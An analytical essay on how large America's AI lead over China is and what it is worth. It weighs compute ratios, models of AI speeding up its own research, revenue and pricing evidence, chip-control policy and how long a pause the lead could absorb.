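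*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These are high enough if σ is above 1. If σ equals 1, a return of 1.9 is enough only when compute's weight is below 47%, and a return of 1.2 only when it is below 17%. Companies' budgets suggest a higher weight. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If spending reflects each input's contribution, compute's weight is 86%, and the return would have to be above 7.

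Uneven progress across the parts of AI development could also slow the loop. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two necessary processes, and AI researchers cut the compute one of them needs to almost nothing. The run is then only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls until they improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to produce temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. They also think AI may speed up research whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code, long before it improves models' judgement or their ability to learn new jobs. In that case, a leader would pull far ahead in programming and mathematics while its lead in other work grew at the usual rate.

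*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI can relieve such bottlenecks. Greater efficiency produces more research per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. If the tasks are complements, running more copies of an AI that can't do one of them helps less and less. The paper's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over σ.

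### How big a software acceleration could be

Forethought, a research organisation, has done much of the work on how fast progress could become if AI fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) has four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI that can do this arrives, the return to research, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, and the distance between today's software and the best possible software.

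Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that the acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They measure a year of progress by the recent combined rate from compute and software, but assume that software alone produces the acceleration, which makes the standard demanding. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, three years of progress is a 3,400-fold increase. Software improvements, at threefold a year, would normally take over seven years to provide that.

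Even in the 60% case, a follower that doesn't share in the acceleration would fall far behind, because a leader that makes three years of progress in one year gains two years on it. But the odds apply only if a software explosion happens. Davidson and Houlden also call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

Later work has looked more closely at *generation time*, the period in which one generation of AI builds the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless generation time quickly falls towards zero. If every generation needs a three-month training run, for instance, there can be only four generations a year, however good the researchers are. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to widen a lead substantially.

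*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that delays also affect how soon an acceleration becomes visible, and that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a self-improvement loop sustains itself. Developers can produce rapid progress just by buying more chips.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers two feedback loops besides software, in which AI designs better chips or works with robots to build more of them. The paper expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it needs only the chips the leader already has. An explosion that involves the whole supply chain would start more gradually and spread across many countries and industries. A country with fewer chips but strong manufacturing might then narrow the compute ratio.

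### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. They estimate that methods improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold, which makes the return to research 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that tenfold compute adds about 15 ECI points. Given these estimates, the loop sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

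To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 ECI points lower. They assume the speed-up from AI was about zero then. In a survey reported in 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain would be only 9% per ECI point, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Other estimates are lower, such as the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

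| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 7.3 times |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam, a futurist who expects rapid progress but no explosion, puts the shortfall at five to ten times, which corresponds in the table to a productivity gain of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold. Much of the disagreement between Naam and people who think the loop is nearly self-sustaining may therefore depend on how far they trust engineers' reports of their own productivity. An earlier METR study that timed programmers, instead of asking them, found that AI tools slowed them down.

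The 15% threshold is uncertain too. The threshold would be 18% to 26% at 9 to 13 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the range that the regressions and model families supported. Faster progress in methods would lower it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, which would double the return to research and cut the threshold to 7%, below the 9% that follows from Anthropic's survey. But if methods improved that fast, each unit of effective compute must have added fewer ECI points. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 12%, if compute grows fivefold a year and the ECI rises 15 points a year.

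AI's growing contribution to research is a better reason to expect the loop to strengthen. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic tested models on choices its researchers had faced, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam points out that the same data include no research tasks that AI completed autonomously.

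Naam's most useful evidence comes from OpenAI's internal records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a model that needs help every few tasks can't yet run a research programme alone.

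The capability data don't show an explosion either. If AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, the ECI would be rising by about 28 points a year instead of 14. It rose at about 19 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is faster than the longer trend, but the rate depends on which two models are compared, and growth in compute could explain the speedup.

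Forecasts vary as widely as the estimates. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because even if an AI could build its successor, new ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI improved.

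The people with the best data mostly work at the AI companies themselves. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that automated research could speed up progress with little notice to the government or public. They recommend that companies publish how much of their research they have automated. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would narrow the estimates more than another survey of engineers would.

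### Whether the follower shares the speed-up

A strong feedback loop widens the capability gap only to the extent that the follower doesn't share in its gains. The formula for methods that reach the follower after a delay gives the size of this effect. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute, both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, and the leader's methods go from improving threefold a year to 81-fold, which quadruples their exponential growth rate. The table applies once the new pace has lasted longer than the lead.

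| Delay before the follower gets the leader's methods | Lead before | Lead after | Old-pace progress in the new lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| As long as the lead itself | 17 months | 17 months | 38 months |

If methods spread immediately, the acceleration halves the lead in calendar months and leaves the capability gap unchanged. If they take six months to spread, the lead still shrinks in months, but the capability gap grows by more than half. Someone who tracked only release dates would think the follower was catching up.

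The AI Futures Project says that companies constantly learn each other's methods by hiring rivals' researchers, reading their publications and studying their models. It expects both America and China to tighten security, but thinks that going too far would slow the leader down. For example, many researchers would quit if a government moved them to an isolated base and banned their phones.

A leading company that sells its best model can also speed up its rivals' research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and that several threatened to leave if they had to switch. It also attributes the success of OpenAI and Anthropic so far to older advantages, since early success attracts money, customers and talented staff. Until recently, AI tools weren't good enough to affect overall research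 progress much, so a widening lead in 2025 would not have been evidence of a feedback loop between better AI and faster research.

Leaders can keep more of the speed-up by using a model internally before they release it, because until then it speeds up only their own research. Delaying release also affects what rivals can learn from. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a six-month delay in releasing American models would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two sides may hardly change.

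But Chinese companies may benefit more from this feedback loop than their overall lag suggests. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk judges that Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model carries out whole programming tasks. Chinese models also seem to have learned most from American models in this area, through distillation and other means. Copied methods may be less useful to a developer with little compute, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the leader's AI researchers mainly find methods that work best in very large training runs, the follower can know all of them and still fall behind.

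### How the argument enters policy

People in Washington often treat the research feedback loop as a reason to tighten chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says the main disagreement is whether AI that builds its successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many of the officials and analysts who favour strict controls argue that such AI may be months away, so America must use its compute advantage now. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others see it as one more step in normal development. They say tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and deprive America of the leverage it gets from selling chips to China.

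Rhodium Group estimated how the ratio of compute installed in America to compute available to Chinese companies would change under two policies. In one, Trump makes deals with Beijing that let Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the other, the American government enforces strict controls on smuggling, renting and sales. The ranges for 2030 depend on how well China's own chip production goes. The last two columns use the usual growth rates to convert the ratios to months.

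| Policy and year | Compute ratio | Lead at 5× yearly growth | Lead at 15× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing, 2027 | 7 | 15 months | 9 months |
| Deals with Beijing, 2030 | 3–5 | 8–12 months | 5–7 months |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 | 19 months | 11 months |
| Strict controls, 2030 | 5–17 | 12–21 months | 7–13 months |

These are ratios of national stocks, so they are a rough guide to the gap between the best models. On these numbers, strict controls add two to four months to the American lead in 2027. If progress continues at its old pace, that is a modest gain that a government might reasonably trade for revenue or influence. If American progress is four times as fast by then and China doesn't share the speed-up, those two to four months would be worth 8 to 16 months of progress at the old pace. The value of the controls therefore depends at least as much on how strongly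 AI speeds up AI research, which nobody outside the companies can measure well, as on the number of chips.

Using AI to speed up AI research also complicates the case for slowing down. Anthropic wants limits on the speed of frontier development and says that America can accept them only if controls slow China as well. Qian notes that people who want a wider lead before slowing down also propose to get it by pushing American AI forward, including through AI that improves itself. That would speed up the research that the limits are meant to slow. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep America from fully committing to either policy.

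## Revenue, price and strategic evidence on what a margin is worth

A compute ratio can be converted to ECI points or months of lead, but neither unit measures what the advantage is worth. Returns to compute are logarithmic, and doubling it adds only about 4 ECI points. Inferring from this that a modest advantage is worth little assumes that value rises in proportion to points, which is probably false.

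A margin can also have three kinds of value. The value of *absolute capability* is the work a model can do, regardless of who else has a similar one. The value of *rank* comes from being better than rivals, as when a customer buys only the best model available. The value of *acting first* comes from doing something before a rival can, and it lasts only if the result holds after the rival catches up. Evidence about one kind of value is weak evidence about the others.

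### When the logarithm cancels

Under logarithmic returns, capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute). Suppose also that value multiplies by ten for every v points of capability:

value = constant × 10^(capability / v)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

value = constant × compute^(b/v).

When capability grows with the logarithm of compute and value grows exponentially with capability, value is a power of compute. A leader with R times the follower's compute gets R^(b/v) times the value. If b/v is 1, a leader with three times the compute gets three times the value, even though it scores only a few points higher on a benchmark index.

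The regressions and model families described earlier support a b of 9 to 13 ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. In an August 2026 update to its forecasts, the AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If revenue is treated as value, v is 15 and the exponent b/v is between 0.6 and about 0.87.

| Compute ratio | Capability gap at 13 points per tenfold | Value ratio, exponent 0.87 | Value ratio, exponent 0.6 |
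|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.3 points | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 6.2 points | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 13 points | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 15.7 points | 11 | 5.3 |

An exponent below 1 still means diminishing returns, but mild ones. With an exponent of 0.87, a developer that uses ten times the compute gets 26% less value from each unit. With an exponent of 0.6, it gets 60% less.

The exponent does not depend on the capability scale. If Epoch AI doubled the scale of the ECI, b and v would both double and their ratio would stay the same. Lewis's objection that the spacing of the index is a convention therefore does not affect the exponent. But the capability scores then contribute nothing to the answer, which depends entirely on how revenue and compute are related.

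The exponential is also only one possible shape. On a task that the follower's model already does perfectly, extra compute adds no value. On a task that only the leader's model is capable enough to do, the leader gets all the value.

### Dividing one trend by another

The 0.87 exponent compares the growth of revenue and effective compute over the same few years, not two companies at the same date, so it does not measure how much revenue extra compute brings in. The AI Futures Project estimates that the ECI rises 15 points a year, so tenfold revenue per 15 points is the same as tenfold revenue per year. The figure of 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute comes from assuming that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The exponent is then ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85, which differs from 0.87 only by rounding.

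Revenue grew in those years for many reasons besides better models, such as companies hiring sales staff and building products, and customers learning what the models were good for. A model released in 2024 and never updated would probably have earned more in 2025 than in 2024. If half of the growth in revenue, on a logarithmic scale, came from adoption that would have happened without better models, then better models raised revenue only 3.2-fold a year. The exponent would fall to 0.43, and a tenfold compute ratio would be worth 2.7 times the revenue instead of 7.4 times.

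The AI Futures Project acknowledges several of these problems. Its fit leaves out the share of a company's compute that serves customers and the profit margin on that service, and the project says that revenue may not be an exponential function of the ECI. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project expects a slowdown and uses five- to sevenfold as its central estimate of current growth. With that range, the exponent is 0.6 to 0.7.

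In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog update, readers raised two more objections. One pointed out that if enough companies are close to the frontier, competition can hold revenue down however capable the models become, so revenue would understate their value. Another argued that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so revenue can keep climbing without much change in what the models are worth. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither reader measured the effect.

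*Coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, is a measure that doesn't rely on prices. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus one, the extra output, grows exponentially. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra output grew twelvefold. After correcting for Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's usual trend, the project estimates that the extra output doubles about every 3.5 months. One of its forecasters prefers five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

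If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a doubling every 3.5 months gives an exponent of 0.88, and a doubling every five months gives 0.61. The match with the revenue figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because uplift, like revenue, is a trend over time, and programmers got better at using the tools over the same period. The surveys may also overstate uplift. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its method biased the result downwards.

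An exponent between about 0.4 and 0.9 seems reasonable, so a threefold compute advantage would multiply value by about 1.6 to 2.7. This estimate applies to absolute capability, since both revenue and uplift rose as models improved, whichever company was ahead.

### Altman's claim of faster-than-exponential value

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", meaning that each extra point multiplies value by more than the last one did. In the formula, v shrinks as models improve, so the exponent b/v keeps rising. Once it passes 1, a leader with ten times the compute gets more than ten times the value.

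Testing Altman's claim requires choosing a scale, because "linearly increasing" means something different on each one. On the ECI, a super-exponential relationship would appear as fewer points for each successive tenfold rise in revenue. The AI Futures Project reports a single figure of 15 points for the whole period, which is plain exponential growth, and the slowdown it expects would raise that figure to 18 to 21 points. The higher figure is a forecast, so it counts for less, but the revenue data show no sign of the acceleration Altman describes.

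One mechanism could produce it. Suppose AI instantly does a share of the tasks in a job and a person does the rest at the old speed. Automating half of the tasks doubles the person's output, automating 80% multiplies it by five, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Going from 50% to 60% therefore adds half a job's worth of output, while going from 80% to 90% adds five jobs' worth. The AI Futures Project models programming in a similar way and expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially as the last human tasks are automated. This supports Altman's claim for jobs that are close to full automation, but provides little evidence about the rest of the economy.

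Noahpinion, an economics blog, discusses two explanations for AI's slow economic impact so far, and either would count against the claim. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. If a new drug has to wait for trials and regulators, a cleverer model that designs it sooner adds little value. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, conjectured that intelligence has diminishing returns because it is a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller. The ECI can't settle this, because although Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum score, that follows from its formula and not from anything about intelligence.

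Altman saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. That conclusion is important to a company that depends on investors, and it can hold without the super-exponential claim. Because chips get cheaper and methods improve, a developer can get ten times the effective compute without spending ten times as much. Anthropic's spending on compute grew a little over fourfold a year while its revenue grew about tenfold. As long as that revenue growth lasts, the investment pays off even with an exponent well below 1.

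### What customers pay for

Comparing rivals at the same date removes the trend over time. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The leading American companies have about 16 times the compute. If revenue scales with compute to the power of 0.87, they should earn about 11 times as much, which is very close to the actual ratio of about 10.

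The capability gap predicts a much smaller difference in revenue. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue, that gap predicts a revenue ratio of 3.4, about a third of the actual one. So capability probably doesn't explain most of the agreement between the revenue and compute ratios. A company with more chips can serve more customers, which ties its revenue to compute even if its models are no better. Most Chinese companies also let anyone download their best models for free, and 80,000 Hours says it is very hard to make money that way. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week, a smaller difference than in revenue. Customers may also pay extra for the very best model, which could explain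 some of what remains, but these figures can't isolate that effect.

Usage data favour the followers, but spending data from about a year earlier favour closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, on traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. According to the Linux Foundation, closed models took 96% of developers' spending on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

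Many developers, then, do not think the frontier model is worth its price for much of their work. Mozilla's price comparisons show why:

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Score gap | Price or cost of the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model | Highest-scoring model | 3 points on Artificial Analysis's index | 60% of the closed model's price |
| Best open model | Claude Fable 5 | 2 points on the same index | 30% of the closed model's price |
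| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 4 points on Terminal-Bench, a coding test | under 20% of the closed model's cost per test |

Price follows the score only loosely, since Claude Fable 5 cost about twice as much as a model that scored a point higher. Altman's other observation, that the price of a given capability falls about tenfold a year, gives a rough benchmark for these premiums. If the price of the newest models stays the same, a model four months behind should cost about 46% as much as the leader. One of the discounts in the first two rows is larger than that implies, and the other is smaller. On this reading, a lead in months allows a higher price for new models, but the premium on any one model disappears as quickly as the follower catches up.

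The evidence from OpenRouter has weaknesses. Epoch AI calls OpenRouter's usage figures somewhat misleading because most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter, whose customers are the ones most willing to switch. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called the report partly advocacy. In addition, the discounts are for models hosted by someone else. A company that runs an open model on one server of its own has to accept a gap of 10 points on Artificial Analysis's index, or 23 points on a single chip.

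Krikorian says that customers decide whether to pay for a closed model for each type of work, not once for the whole organisation. That fits the idea that each task has a standard beyond which extra capability is worth little. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing on this basis by spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the underlying bet that models tailored to particular industries will bring economic benefits sooner than frontier models, and that low prices will win customers in developing countries. If the bet is right, extra capability eventually adds little value for a large share of ordinary work, and the exponent of 0.87 overstates what a compute advantage is worth there.

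Kimi K3 was at most three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index in the summer. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese models, though part of the increase came from a change to the index. If developers value capability highly, they should have moved back to closed models over the autumn, even at higher prices. If they haven't, price matters more to them than a gap of that size.

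Some companies and investors have shown what they think a lead is worth by paying for it. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic might give up about 5–7% of its revenue through its new measures against distillation. If the measures removed all of the 6.5 months that Chinese developers are thought to gain from distillation, Anthropic would be paying about 1% of its revenue for each month of lead over them. This implies that Anthropic thinks the lead is worth at least that much, counting both the value of ranking ahead and, since it cites national security, the value of being able to act first.

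Investors have paid far more. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by The Next Web. That comparison leaves out Chinese state money, which Anthropic puts at tens of billions of dollars across AI and chips. The investment also reflects what investors hope to earn, and most of them are betting on the growth of the whole market as well as on one side's lead.

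### How many months are enough

Politicians and AI companies argue about the lead mainly in terms of acting first. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The revenue figures allow a rough estimate of what a month is worth commercially. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rises 14 ECI points a year, or 1.2 points a month, which corresponds to about 20% more revenue at 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue. This estimate has all the problems of the revenue trend, and it measures the value of a better model rather than the value of acting before China.

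Sacks used the argument to oppose regulation. NDTV reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he said America could not risk slowing AI down with excessive rules. 80,000 Hours objects that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The earlier conversions support this objection, because rules that add a few per cent to costs take days off the lead, whereas selling advanced chips to China freely could take off more than a year. Someone who believes that every month counts should therefore care much more about chip sales than about regulation.

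Anthropic's *2028* compares two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when American companies make a breakthrough in 2028, China gets similar capabilities only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", and China gains influence by selling cheaper models that are good enough and by adopting AI faster at home. Today's lag, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023, is closer to the bad scenario than to the good one. On Anthropic's view, then, the present lead is already worth rather little, and most of the value comes from the months beyond the first year.

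The paper's best concrete example of the benefit of acting first is Mythos Preview. With access to it, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. A few months of exclusive access are enough for this kind of benefit, so the example supports a shorter lead than the 12 to 24 months the paper recommends. Anthropic justifies the longer lead with broader claims, such as that it would give democracies time to set the rules for AI and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. Nobody has measured those effects, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it proposes.

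Today's compute ratio of about 16 could support a 12-month lead, but not a 24-month one. At the growth rate implied by the Institute for Progress's estimates, about 13-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of 13 and a 24-month lead requires 169, even if Chinese developers gain nothing from distillation.

According to a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, being first to build superintelligence would probably not be decisive. If an American company built it, Chinese companies would probably follow closely, much as other countries followed America to the atomic bomb, so America might not keep a monopoly for long. The commentary also argues that the race has no end point and that spreading AI through the economy matters as well as building the best model. Anthropic agrees that the race has no end point, but disagrees with the commentary about whether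 a temporary monopoly would produce lasting gains. The answer depends partly on how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

Dario Amodei's argument about pacing treats the lead as time that democracies can use to be cautious, so he wants it to be "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian). The calculation depends on how much of the lead America wants to keep. The table assumes that the lead is seven months and that Chinese progress continues at its old pace.

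| Lead that America insists on keeping | Length of a complete pause | Time at half speed | Time at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | None | None | None |

The choice of minimum lead changes the answer more than any plausible error in measuring the gap. These times are also probably too short, since Chinese developers would have less to learn from if America slowed down. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese companies. America could thus lose some of the value of absolute capability in a slowdown without falling much in rank.

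Nobody has set a minimum lead. Qian found no number in Washington, and infers from American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the question has become psychological. In her view, people see China's measured lag and still believe that it is winning because they count other advantages, such as electricity, talent and data, that hardly affect the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but can't turn it into compute without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian warns that if fear of such advantages sets the required lead, people can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation.

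She is right that the number is missing, but measuring the gap better won't provide it, because it depends on what the lead is for. Holding each new model back for 30 days of testing uses one month of lead. Giving defenders time to repair software before open-weight models can attack it takes perhaps four to seven months, the range of UK AISI's estimates for how far those models trail. Preventing China from ever catching up would take a much larger lead, and by the arithmetic above no realistic compute ratio would guarantee it.
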